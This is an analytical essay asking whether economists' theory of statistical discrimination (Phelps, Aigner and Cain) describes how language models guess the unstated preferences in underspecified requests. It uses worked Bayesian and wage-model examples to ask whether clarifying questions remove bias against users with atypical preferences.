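# Statistical discrimination and AI guesses about what users want, and whether asking removes the bias

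## Requests that leave things out, and the argument to be tested

Statistical discrimination means judging an individual partly by the average of the individual's group, or by how reliable the evidence about that group is. Economists developed the idea to explain how employers treat applicants they know little about. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have little information about their users. People type a short request that leaves out most of what they want, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in the population. Some computer scientists propose that the model should ask the user instead. Economic theory seems to support this proposal, because in that theory better information about a person reduces reliance on the group. It is less clear that a theory about employers applies to language models.

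*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example request "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July". The request specifies the country, length and month, but not the budget, the traveller's nationality (which determines whether they need a visa), whether children are coming, how far everyone can walk in the July heat, or whether the traveller likes temples. The sample reply goes from Beijing to Xi'an to Shanghai, which is a sensible trip and probably close to what most first-time visitors have in mind.

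A request is underspecified when it leaves out details of the result that the user has preferences about. An ambiguous request, by contrast, has two or more readings, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that these readings are visible in the wording. Nothing in the wording marks a missing detail, so a model can assume a value without saying so and give a confident answer.

People leave out preferences often enough to matter. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches the web and writes a long report. They found 203 cases where a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final query contained information that the original lacked, and in 33% of those, the missing information included a preference, such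 as a criterion for comparison or a format. Since every case came from a researcher who tried again, the figures show what people forget to say but not how often an ordinary request is incomplete.

### How a model fills the gap

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The model learns which continuations are common. Travel writing about a week in China mentions Beijing far more often than Guizhou, so if a user asks for an itinerary and gives no other details, the model will tend to start it in Beijing.

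Developers then tune the model on people's ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and further training pushes the model towards the sort of answer they preferred. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of such ratings, two different models answered each prompt and at least three people judged each pair independently. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) note in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that earlier collections merged several raters' judgements into one label by majority choice. If four raters like a packed itinerary and a fifth wants free afternoons, the label is "packed" and the data no longer records the fifth rater's preference.

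Some developers also write the rule down. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the assistant should assume preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and avoid trivial questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. The company has since revised the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with the old one and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice.

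A majority default gives the same completion to everyone who leaves a feature open, on the assumption that most people want it. Putting Beijing first for all of them is an example. A group-based guess changes with a cue to the user's social group, such as a name or a dialect.

Instead of guessing, a model can ask a clarifying question before or during the task to get a missing detail. OpenAI's 2025 text says that if a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the assistant should ask about tone and shared memories, since a generic card is of little use. If a user wants to know the popular colleges in Rochester, the text says the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, answer, and mention the assumption. Asking is justified only when a wrong guess would be worse for the user than the nuisance of the question.

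In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer such questions directly in ordinary use. Wen and colleagues gave three agents research queries with details removed. The agents most often answered with no sign of having noticed a gap. When they did notice one, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

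### How good the guesses are

Yang and colleagues measured how often a model meets requirements that its prompt leaves out. They assembled 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of computer code. A travel requirement might be to mention visa rules or to warn about weather. Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and they rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. Scripts and a language-model judge checked each output against all 20. The judge agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

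Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the request left it out, and 93.1% less often in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, they met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, reaching that rate in 70.7% of cases, and worst on requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as the weather warning, at 22.9%. Yang and colleagues suggest that format requirements are more universal, so tuning has already built them in.

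The guesses were also unstable. How well a model met an unstated requirement varied with the rest of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 8.9%, more than double that for stated requirements. Between two versions of the same model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

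These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest of the three in the main comparison guessed the most, so current models may well guess better. The more serious limit here is the choice of requirements. Developers had already put them in their prompts, or at least one of three annotators had marked them as important, and many are things nearly every user would want, such as being told about a visa. The experiment shows that models are often good at guessing common wishes, but it gives little evidence about how well they guess a wish that one user in ten has.

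When Wen and colleagues removed preferences from research queries, answer quality usually fell less than when they removed the scope or the technical terms, and the drop was often not statistically significant. But they scored answers against benchmark rubrics, and an average score across queries can be high even when a few users get answers that are useless to them.

So guessing is often useful. It saves people from spelling out what almost everybody wants, and a model that asked about everything would be tiresome. But the averages don't show which users are affected by the wrong guesses.

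### Prior, signal and updating

Suppose 100 people send the China request. Eighty want to see the famous sights, and 20 would rather spend the week walking in the countryside. A model that knows only these proportions should estimate a 20% chance that the sender is a walker. This is its prior, its belief about a person before it has any evidence about them. If it must produce one plan, it should plan for sights, which will be right for the 80 who want them and wrong for all 20 walkers.

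Now suppose the request mentions hiking boots. The boots are a signal: evidence that goes with the hidden preference but does not settle it. Say that 60% of walkers mention boots and 10% of sightseers do. That makes 12 walkers and 8 sightseers, so a sender who mentions boots is a walker with probability 12/20, or 60%. Moving from the prior to the new belief is called updating, and Bayes' rule gives the general form:

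P(walker | boots) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

The model should now plan a walking trip for anyone who mentions boots. The table compares this case with two others. In the first, the hint is weaker, because 60% of walkers and 40% of sightseers mention comfortable shoes. In the second, the model asks a direct question, which 5% of each group answer wrongly, perhaps because they misread it.

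| What the model has to go on | Chance that a sender who gives the signal is a walker | Wrong plans among 80 sightseers | Wrong plans among 20 walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% (the prior) | 0 | 20 |
| Comfortable shoes | 27% | 0 | 20 |
| Hiking boots | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| The answer "walking" to a direct question | 83% | 4 | 1 |

The shoes change the model's belief but none of its plans. A model can therefore update correctly on a weak signal and still serve the walkers no better. The boots do help the walkers, but eight sightseers get a walking trip they did not want. Only asking directly gives a low error rate in both groups.

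The walkers are a minority in what they prefer, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not they are also a social minority.

### The argument

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, warn that inferences about unstated preferences "may privilege majority viewpoints and disadvantage users with atypical preferences". They propose asking the user, and they model mathematically when a question is worth the user's trouble. Their examples include a traveller choosing between museums and restaurants, and an email that could be long and polite or short and direct.

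They use priors and Bayes' rule, which is also the economists' equipment, but they do not invoke Edmund Phelps, the economist who in 1972 described an employer blending an applicant's test score with the average of the applicant's group. Phelps is missing from their reference list, and from the list in the version that Park and colleagues published in conference proceedings. The comparison with employers is therefore an addition to their case, and their model does not fall if the comparison does. Its attraction is that it seems to supply a reason, from outside computer science, to expect that asking will work. Written out, the argument has five premises:

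1. A model that fills a gap makes the same inference as Phelps's employer.
2. The model's picture of the population is accurate.
3. The errors fall on people with unusual preferences.
4. Individuating information, meaning evidence about this person as opposed to evidence about the group, shrinks the influence of the group.
5. Asking the user, or elicitation, supplies that information, and the model uses it.

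Conclusion: asking removes the bias.

All five premises hold in the China example because the example stipulates them. They may not hold for real models, and small changes to the numbers show how much the argument depends on each one. Suppose premise 2 is false, and the model assumes that 5% of people are walkers when the true share is 20%. When someone mentions hiking boots, the model now estimates a 24% chance that they are a walker, instead of the correct 60%, and gives them the sights. Even the plain answer "walking" would raise the model's estimate from 5% to only 50%, if it allows for the same 5% of wrong answers.

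Premise 5 joins two claims, and one can be true without the other, since a user may answer clearly and the output may still not follow the answer. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7% of the time; with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o averaged 85.0%. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), which examines underspecified financial queries, includes cases where a model retrieved the missing fact but did not use it.

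The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 4, because an influence can shrink without disappearing. With the correct prior, the model is 83% confident that a walker who answers "walking" prefers walking, but 99% confident that a sightseer who answers "sights" prefers sights, even though both answered the same question honestly. This difference does no harm if the model goes with the more likely preference, since both users then get the right plan. But if the model required 90% confidence before departing from the usual itinerary, it would send the walker to Beijing.

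## Phelps's model of statistical discrimination

The support for premise 4, that evidence about a person shrinks the influence of the group, goes back to Phelps's three-page article *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). It starts with a traveller in a strange town who can have dinner at the hotel or somewhere else. If checking the restaurants is too much trouble, and the traveller believes the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time, it makes sense to eat out without checking. This rule discriminates against the hotel, which would sometimes have served the better dinner. Similarly, an employer who believes that Black applicants or women are less qualified on average may use race or sex as a substitute for the missing facts when finding out about each person costs too much.

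Unlike the traveller, who knows nothing about tonight's hotel dinner, an employer usually has some information about an applicant, such as a test score. Most of the article is about how to combine that score with a belief about the applicant's group.

### Score, noise and group mean

The employer wants to know an applicant's skill but sees only a score, which equals the true skill plus noise. The noise covers things like luck on the day or a badly worded question. It averages zero and has no connection with skill. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, wrote the employer's best prediction as a weighted average. With m for the group mean and λ for the reliability of the score (they use α and γ), it is:

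predicted skill = (1 − λ) × m + λ × score

λ = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of noise)

Variance measures spread, so λ is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences in skill. The employer can take the score at face value if λ is 1, but must rely on the group mean alone if λ is 0, because the score is then pure noise.

A small example shows why a sensible employer doesn't take the score as an exact measure of skill. Of 16 applicants, four have a skill of 90, eight have 100 and four have 110. At each level, a quarter of the applicants lose 10 points on the test through bad luck, half score their true skill, and a quarter gain 10 through good luck. Skill and luck are equally spread out, so λ is 0.5. Of the four applicants who score 110, two have a skill of 110 and two have a skill of 100 and were lucky. Nobody has a skill of 120, so nobody scored 110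 through bad luck. The four have an average skill of 105, as the formula predicts (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 110). An employer who paid them for a skill of 110 would overpay by 5 points of skill on average.

Phelps assumes that skill and noise are normally distributed, which makes the straight-line rule exact at every score. Aigner and Cain add that employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce, because a firm that predicts badly will lose money to firms that predict well.

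### When group means differ

A second group of 16 has skills of 80, 90 and 100 in the same proportions, and the same luck on the test. Only one of them scores 110, a person with a skill of 100 who was lucky. So an employer who sees a score of 110 should predict a skill of 105 for a member of the first group and 100 for a member of the second. This is Phelps's Case 1, in which the employer believes that growing up Black is a social disadvantage that lowers the average qualification of Black applicants. The table gives the predictions for a score of 110 at different levels of reliability.

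| Reliability (λ) | Prediction if the group mean is 100 | Prediction if the group mean is 90 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 108 | 106 | 2 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

The gap equals (1 − λ) times the difference between the group means, whatever the score. Premise 4 rests on this result. Averaging several tests raises λ because independent errors partly cancel. If one test has a λ of 0.5, the average of two equally good tests has a λ of 0.67, and the average of four has a λ of 0.8. The gap falls from 5 with one test to 3.3 with two and 2 with four, and it closes completely only when no noise is left.

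The same pay gap exists between equally skilled members of the two groups. The noise averages zero, so on average people with a true skill of 110 score 110, and the employer pays them 105 if they belong to the first group and 100 if they belong to the second. Both amounts are below 110 because the rule pulls everyone's pay towards the mean of their own group. The average error is (1 − λ) times a person's distance from that mean, so it is zero for someone at the mean and largest for those furthest from it. Aigner and Cain call the unequal pay of equally skilled people "profoundly disturbing", but take some consolation from the thought that the inequality should shrink as employers learn more.

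An employer who could not see which group applicants belonged to would pay those with equal scores the same. Phelps mentions the Boston Symphony Orchestra, which auditioned musicians behind an opaque screen. If the two groups in the example are the same size, the employer's best straight-line rule predicts a skill of 104 for anyone who scores 110. Average pay is then 98 in the first group, whose average skill is 100, and 92 in the second, whose average skill is 90. Aigner and Cain would call that discrimination against the first group. In their view, an employer who pays less for the same score because of a real difference in averages is not discriminating, although discrimination in schools may well have caused the difference.

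In Phelps's model, the employer only has to believe the difference is real, whether from past experience or from what Phelps calls "prevailing sociological beliefs". Aigner and Cain added the condition that employers judge the averages correctly. In their 1974 draft, *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, they acknowledge that the match between assessment and actual productivity is "not explicit" in Phelps's article.

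### When the scores of one group are noisier

Suppose instead that both groups have a mean of 100, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other. The employer now has no reason to think either group is better on average. Yet for a score of 120, the formula predicts 116 in the group with reliable scores and 110 in the group with noisy ones. For a score of 80, it predicts 84 and 90, respectively. The employer gives less weight to noisy scores, which hurts high scorers in that group and helps low scorers.

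Reliability can differ between groups for ordinary reasons. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the SAT, an American college entrance test, predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, mention language barriers between employers and minority applicants as another reason.

Fang and Moro, as textbooks often do, present noisier tests for Black applicants as Phelps's second case. Phelps discusses that possibility in one short paragraph near the end, headed "A further case". In his own Case 2, the employer believes that skill varies more among Black applicants than among white ones. If the tests are equally noisy, the score then predicts skill better for Black applicants, so λ is higher for them. Suppose Black applicants have a mean of 90 and a λ of 0.8, while white applicants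 have a mean of 100 and a λ of 0.5. At a score of 110, the employer predicts 106 for the Black applicant and 105 for the white one. The white applicant gets the higher prediction only at scores below about 107.

Aigner and Cain found Case 2 implausible, partly because of the SAT evidence. Case 2 also implies that the pay gap between Black and white workers should narrow and eventually reverse as schooling or experience increases, but most of the data they knew of showed the gap widening. So they made the noisier test their main case and assumed that the groups had equal average skill, which also separates the effect of bad information from that of any difference in skill.

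### Equal averages

Their main complaint was that Phelps's model "does not constitute economic discrimination, statistical or otherwise". They define group discrimination as average pay that is out of line with average productivity. In the example with unequal reliability, both groups have an average skill of 100 and an average score of 100, so average pay in each group is (1 − λ) × 100 + λ × 100 = 100, whatever λ is. A law requiring equal pay for equal scores would not change the noisier group's average pay, because its high scorers would gain as much as its low scorers lost.

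Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, explains that this equality does not depend on bell curves. If an employer updates rationally, its predictions for a group's members must average out to what it believed about the group beforehand. So if pay rises in a straight line with predicted skill, two groups with the same skills get the same average pay, however accurately the tests measure each group's skills. Onuchic distinguishes group-level discrimination, which the model rules out under these conditions, from individual-level discrimination, which remains.

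Aigner and Cain are right about the averages, but an applicant with a skill of 120 can expect 110 in the noisier group and 116 in the other. The extra 6 points that an applicant with a skill of 80 gets in the noisier group don't make up for that loss. Better information also doesn't help everyone in the noisier group. If the reliability of that information rises from 0.5 to 0.8, members with a skill of 120 go from 110 to 116 on average, and members with a skill of 80 fall from 90 to 84. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model where applicants pay to send a signal: greater precision helps the average applicant but can widen the gap between strong and weak applicants.

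### Making unreliability costly

Having argued that Phelps's model was not one of discrimination, Aigner and Cain looked for changes that would make it one. The first was to assume that employers dislike risk. A cautious employer prefers a worker who will certainly produce 110 to one who may equally well produce 100 or 120, and therefore deducts something for uncertainty:

offer = predicted skill − k × remaining variance

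Here k measures the employer's caution, and the remaining variance, the uncertainty left after seeing the score, is (1 − λ) times the variance of skill. If the variance of skill is 100 in both groups, the remaining variance is 20 in the group where λ is 0.8 and 50 in the group where λ is 0.5. With k at 0.1, the employer deducts 2 points from every offer in the first group and 5 from every offer in the second. Average pay is then 98 in the first group and 95 in the second, although the groups are equally skilled. Under Aigner and Cain's own definition, the group with the noisier scores now faces discrimination.

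They did not think this explained much. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, less cautious employers would bid up the wages of the undervalued group, and a large penalty would give somebody a reason to write a better test. The model also predicts that the noisier group earns more at low scores (below 90 in this example), and they knew of no data showing that. The actual pay gap between workers with the same schooling, perhaps 10% to 30%, seemed too big for caution to explain.

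They also added a hiring cut-off, an idea they took from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. In the extreme version, the firm wants only people with above-average skill, and its test predicts skill perfectly for white applicants but not at all for Black applicants. The firm hires the more skilled half of the white applicants. It predicts exactly average skill for every Black applicant and, after allowing for the cost of hiring and of mistakes, hires none of them.

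The effect remains in less extreme cases. Suppose the reliabilities are still 0.8 and 0.5, skill has a variance of 100 in both groups, and the firm hires anyone whose predicted skill is at least 110. An applicant from the group with reliable scores needs 112.5 on the test, and about 13% score that high. An applicant from the noisier group needs 120, and about 8% score that high. If the firm raises its standard to 115, the shares fall to 4.7% and 1.7%. Low scorers in the noisier group still have their predictions pulled up towards the mean, but this doesn't get them hired if they remain below the firm's standard. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites a proof that the noisier group is under-represented whenever a rational decision-maker selects fewer than half of the candidates.

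The noisier group's disadvantage comes from the firm's correction for noise. If the firm ignored the difference in reliability and hired everyone who scored at least 120, it would hire about 4% of the group with reliable scores and 8% of the noisier group, because luck gives the noisier group more extreme scores. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives this reversal in general form and adds that the people hired from the noisier group would be less skilled on average.

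The cut-off is the more convincing of the two changes because it requires only a limited number of places and no assumption about the employer's attitude to risk. Aigner and Cain thought it fitted college admissions better than the labour market. Fang and Moro describe a third route, due to Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, in which workers decide how much to invest in their own skills before they apply. The return on an hour of study is proportional to λ, the fraction of any improvement that shows up in pay. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, members of the noisier group invest five-eighths as much as members of the other group, so they end up less skilled on average even though the two groups started out equal.

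### Information that changes a decision

So far the employer has offered only one job and decided only on pay or hiring. In *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination*, Chambers and Echenique (2018) consider a firm that also decides which job to give each worker. In their model, average pay can differ between groups even if the firm is not cautious and applies no cut-off.

They give an example with three types of worker, equally common in groups A and B. In one job, a type-1 worker produces 1 and the others produce nothing. In the other job, a type-1 worker produces nothing, a type-2 worker produces 0.5 and a type-3 worker produces 3. Group A's test identifies type-1 workers but cannot distinguish types 2 and 3, while group B's test identifies type-3 workers but cannot distinguish types 1 and 2. The firm pays workers what it expects them to produce.

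In group A, the firm puts type 1 in the first job and everyone else in the second, and average output is 1.5. In group B, it puts type 3 in the second job. It can't tell the others apart, so its best option is to put them all in the first job, where type-2 workers produce nothing. Average output in group B is 1.33, so its members earn less on average than equally skilled people in group A.

At a firm with one job that suits types 1 and 2 and another that suits only type 3, group B would earn more, so its test is not worse in general. Chambers and Echenique conclude that discrimination can arise when an employer has different information about two groups, even if that information is not better for either group. They prove that discrimination is impossible only if the mix of skills in a group completely determines the mix of test results. In *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*,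 Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022) call discrimination "inevitable" because, whenever two groups have the same skills but different patterns of test results, some firm will pay them differently on average.

The 2022 paper also shows that Phelps, Aigner and Cain were partly right. It counts one group's test as less informative if adding random errors to the other group's test would reproduce it. Some firms then pay the group with the less informative test less on average, and no firm pays it more. If neither test is less informative in this sense, some firms pay one group more on average and other firms pay the other group more.

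These results matter for language models because choosing an itinerary is more like assigning a job than setting a wage. An employer can adjust a wage a little for each piece of evidence, but a traveller to China gets one plan or the other.

Escudé and colleagues extend the result to employers who must pay for an interview to learn anything about a person. Suppose the firm from the earlier example, which hires at a predicted skill of 110 or more, gains 1 for every point above 110. Seeing a score is then worth 0.59 on average if λ is 0.8, and 0.25 if λ is 0.5. If an interview costs 0.4, the firm interviews only the group with reliable scores. In general, any firm that refuses to interview the group with more informative scores also refuses the other group, and some firms refuse only the group with less informative scores. People in that group may therefore never get the chance to provide information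 about themselves.

More information narrows the gap between groups in the bell-curve model with a single job, but Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, found that it can widen the gap when a firm has several jobs. In one of their examples, an ordinary job yields 1 from a skilled worker and 0 from an unskilled one, while a demanding job yields 4 from a skilled worker and loses 4 with an unskilled one. The paper is mainly about firms that misjudge groups, but the example also works for a firm that judges them correctly. Suppose that three quarters of one group and one quarter of the other are skilled. To compare groups with the same mix of skills, we take equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people from each.

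| How often the test is right | Gap in average pay between equally skilled samples |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 1.75 |
| 70% | 1.50 |
| 80% | 1.58 |
| 90% | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0 |

As the test's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gap grows. High scorers from the mostly skilled group already have the demanding job, where extra certainty about a worker is worth a lot. High scorers from the other group are still in the ordinary job, because the test isn't yet accurate enough to change the firm's mind about them. They are like the walkers who mentioned comfortable shoes and still got the sightseeing plan. Once the test is right more than 80% of the time, the firm gives high scorers from both groups the demanding job, and the gap falls quickly.

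Premise 4 therefore holds in a weaker form than the formula suggests. Perfect information removes the influence of the group, and nearly perfect information always reduces the pay gap. But a moderate improvement may do little for the people the group average misrepresents, or may help other people more than it helps them.

### Distaste and self-fulfilling beliefs

The article calls Phelps's employer "liberal", with no objection to working alongside anyone. By contrast, in Onuchic's summary of Gary Becker's earlier theory of discrimination, employers dislike employing Black workers and will give up some profit to avoid it, even though Black and white workers are equally productive.

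A single observation may not distinguish Phelps's theory from Becker's. Suppose, in Becker's model, two groups have the same mean of 100, λ is 0.5, and an employer's dislike of one group takes 5 points off every offer to its members. For a score of 110, the offers are 105 and 100, the same as in Phelps's model with means of 100 and 90. But if λ rises to 0.8, Phelps's employer offers 108 and 106, while Becker's offers 108 and 103. With a perfect test, the gap is zero in Phelps's model and still 5 in Becker's. More information removes only the part of a bias that comes from a lack of information. Phelps did not claim to know how much actual discrimination was of this kind, and warned that such discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

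Economists often cite Phelps together with Kenneth Arrow, whose theory from the same period also accounts for discrimination without assuming that employers dislike a group. As Fang and Moro explain, Phelps takes the difference between groups as given, while in Arrow's theory the groups start out identical and employers' low expectations of one group discourage its members from acquiring skills, which makes the expectations come true.

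## Whether a majority default is statistical discrimination

Phelps's employer and a language model both have to act on a trait they cannot see. Each part of the employer's problem has a counterpart in the chat:

| Phelps's model | A chat with an underspecified request |
|---|---|
| Employer | Language model |
| Worker | User |
| Skill | What the user wants from the feature left open |
| Score | The wording of the request and any other hints |
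| Reliability of the score (λ) | How much of the variation in those hints reflects what users want |
| Group | For a majority default, all users together; for a group-based guess, users who share a cue such as a name or dialect |
| Wage | The completion |

Both inferences start from an average and adjust it towards the evidence. If a request contains no hint about a feature, λ is 0 and the guess comes entirely from the average. Premise 1 holds so far.

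A majority default differs from statistical discrimination as Phelps describes it, because the model uses a single mean for all users, while Phelps's employer checks which group an applicant belongs to and uses that group's mean. The gap Phelps found between people with equal scores came from the difference between their group means, so it doesn't arise when there is only one mean. Two users who type the same words get the same itinerary, regardless of their group.

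The closest thing to a majority default in Phelps's article is the screen at the Boston Symphony's auditions, which kept the orchestra from using group averages. Hiding the musicians' groups protected them, since they all wanted the job, but ignoring a user's group in a chat can do harm because users want different things. For example, not every traveller wants to go to Beijing.

Some definitions of statistical discrimination are broad enough to cover the default anyway. Aigner and Cain quote the economist Lester Thurow, who says it occurs whenever someone judges a person by the average of "the group, or groups, to which he or she belongs". All users form a group, so a majority default would count, but so would every inference from incomplete evidence. Aigner and Cain replied that the definition means little until Thurow explains whether a test score is a person's own characteristic or only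 places the person in the group with that score. They would call the walkers' complaint individual discrimination. An employer who pays all college graduates their average productivity, for example, underpays the best of them without discriminating between groups. Aigner and Cain thought some individual discrimination was inevitable.

Language models seem to have defaults of this kind. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries alternative replies to everyday chatbot prompts. The replies leaned towards different values, such as religious or secular ones, and people in every country disagreed widely about which they preferred. Then 21 models answered the same prompts, 20 times each. Their English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that included only 41% of people's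 scores. The models could write other answers. When a prompt asked for four replies representing diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. The 41% figure is a difficulty for premise 2, because a range that covers so few people may not reflect the majority's taste.

Wu, Chen and colleagues found something similar in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), using small open models and survey questions. In 56.8% of the question-country pairs they examined, no answer had more than 60% support. A model given only the country still put too much probability on one answer. Kearney, Binns and Gal found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) that models also react to cues about race, gender and age. Both kinds of guess therefore occur in practice.

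### An example with two groups

Suppose 100 users ask for a dinner menu without saying whether it should contain meat. Group A has 80 of these users, 10% of whom want a meatless menu. Group B has the other 20, 60% of whom want one. So 8 people in A and 12 in B want a meatless menu, or 20% of all users.

| What the model does | Wrong menus in B (20 users) | Wrong menus in A (80 users) | All wrong menus |
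|---|---|---|---|
| Majority default: meat for everyone | 12, all of whom want X | 8, all of whom want X | 20 |
| Group-based guess: X for B, meat for A | 8, all of whom want meat | 8, all of whom want X | 16 |
| Asks, and gets a reliable answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group-based guess fails 40% of B and 10% of A, while the default fails 60% of B and 10% of A, so the guess makes fewer mistakes and narrows the difference between the groups. But the eight members of B it fails want meat, which the default would have given them, and people in A with the same taste still get meat. This is the wrong that Phelps's model describes, in which a decision-maker treats two people differently because of their groups, even though they are alike in the trait that matters. The default treats people with the same taste alike, since it gives meat eaters in both groups what they want and fails everyone else.

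So premise 1 is true of group-based guesses and only partly true of majority defaults.

Knowing users' groups doesn't help the eight people in A who want X, and it might not help B either. If 45% of B wanted X instead of 60%, most of B would want meat, so a model given everyone's group would still serve meat to all 100 users. Nine of the 20 people in B would get the wrong menu.

Bayes' rule treats membership of B exactly like the mention of hiking boots in the China example. Twelve of the 20 people who want X belong to B, as do 8 of the 80 who don't, and in the China example 12 walkers and 8 sightseers mentioned boots. But a traveller who mentions boots has told the model something about this trip, whereas a user's name or dialect would be the same whatever they wanted for dinner.

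### The same dinner for every guest

Philosophers and lawyers call it indirect discrimination when a rule treats everyone alike but still puts one group at a disadvantage. *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, a philosophical article, sets three conditions for it: the agent treats members of the group the same as other people, the treatment harms a larger proportion of the group or harms its members more severely, and it does so because they belong to the group.

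In one of the article's cases, a host serves pork ribs to all the guests, some of whom are Jewish, Muslim or vegetarian. The host treats them equally in the article's sense, since serving everyone the same dish does not require telling the guests apart. A majority default for menus closely fits this description, because everyone gets meat, which is wrong for 60% of B and 10% of A.

The third condition rules out coincidences. In another of the article's cases, a factory owner fires everyone born in an even month, all of whom happen to have long surnames. This is not discrimination against people with long surnames. For the menus, the condition holds if people in B avoid meat for a reason related to being in B, such as a religious rule. It fails if the 20 users who wrote in that day happened to include an unusual number of vegetarians.

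Even so, the label fits some of the affected users better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* discusses an employer who fires everyone under 5′10″, so more women than men lose their jobs. A tall woman keeps her job and a short man loses his, and it is unclear whether either of them suffers indirect discrimination. The meat eaters in B are like the tall woman, and the eight people in A who want X are like the short man.

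According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prevailing view is that a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory only if the disadvantage is suitably connected to past direct discrimination against people with the same trait. On this view, the walkers in the China example would have no claim, because nobody has discriminated against them for walking, but members of B might have one. Yet the model fails both groups in the same way, by giving them what most other people want. Some philosophers would add that a rule is not discriminatory if its benefits outweigh the disadvantage, and a default does save everyone from having to answer a question.

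These categories may also be a poor fit for machines. According to *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, some of the usual tests for telling direct from indirect discrimination seem to fail when an algorithm makes the decision. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia, for instance, direct discrimination requires the perpetrator to have the victim's trait in mind, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a language model.

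Classifying the default as indirect discrimination weakens the economic argument for asking users what they want. Phelps showed that better information narrows the gap between people from different groups who have the same score. A majority default gives everyone the same guess, so that gap is already zero. If better information helps the people a default fails, the reason must be a different one.

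### Distance from the average

The reason is that a completion has to match what the user wants. Suppose the open feature is the pace of an itinerary, on a scale where the average user wants 50. As in Phelps's model, the hints in a request equal the user's true preference plus noise, and the model's best guess is (1 − λ) × m + λ × hints. Subtracting the preference from the guess gives the error:

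error = (1 − λ) × (m − preference) + λ × noise

The first part pulls the plan towards the average, and the second comes from misleading hints. Squaring the error makes misses in either direction count as losses. For a user with a given preference, the noise averages zero, so the cross term disappears and leaves:

expected squared error = (1 − λ)² × (distance from m)² + λ² × variance of noise

If preferences have a variance of 100, a λ of 0.5 implies a noise variance of 100, and a λ of 0.8 implies a noise variance of 25. The table compares a user who wants the average pace with one who wants a pace of 70.

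| Reliability (λ) | Error for a user at 50 | Error for a user at 70 | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 272 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 125 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Premise 3 holds here even though there are no groups. The user at 70 does worse than the user at 50 at every level of reliability short of 1, and also has the most to gain from better information. The user at 50 does best when the model ignores hints. As λ rises from 0 to 0.5, this user's error grows from 0 to 25, because the model begins to act on hints that are sometimes wrong. The eight sightseers who mentioned boots got a walking trip for the same reason.

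No other way of weighting the hints gives a lower average error, so the model isn't making a mistake. If it took the hints at face value, every user would have the same expected error, equal to the variance of the noise. With λ at 0.5, that would double the average error from 50 to 100. Only users more than 17 points from the mean would benefit, about 8% of the total if preferences follow a bell curve.

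Aigner and Cain's objection to Phelps, that overpayments and underpayments cancel out within a group, does not apply here. With λ at 0.5, a user who wants a pace of 70 gets 60 on average, and a user who wants 30 gets 40. The average pace is 50, which is also the average of what the two users want, but the first user is bored and the second is exhausted. In a payroll, a less skilled worker gains the 10 points that a skilled worker loses, but neither user here benefits from the 10-point error.

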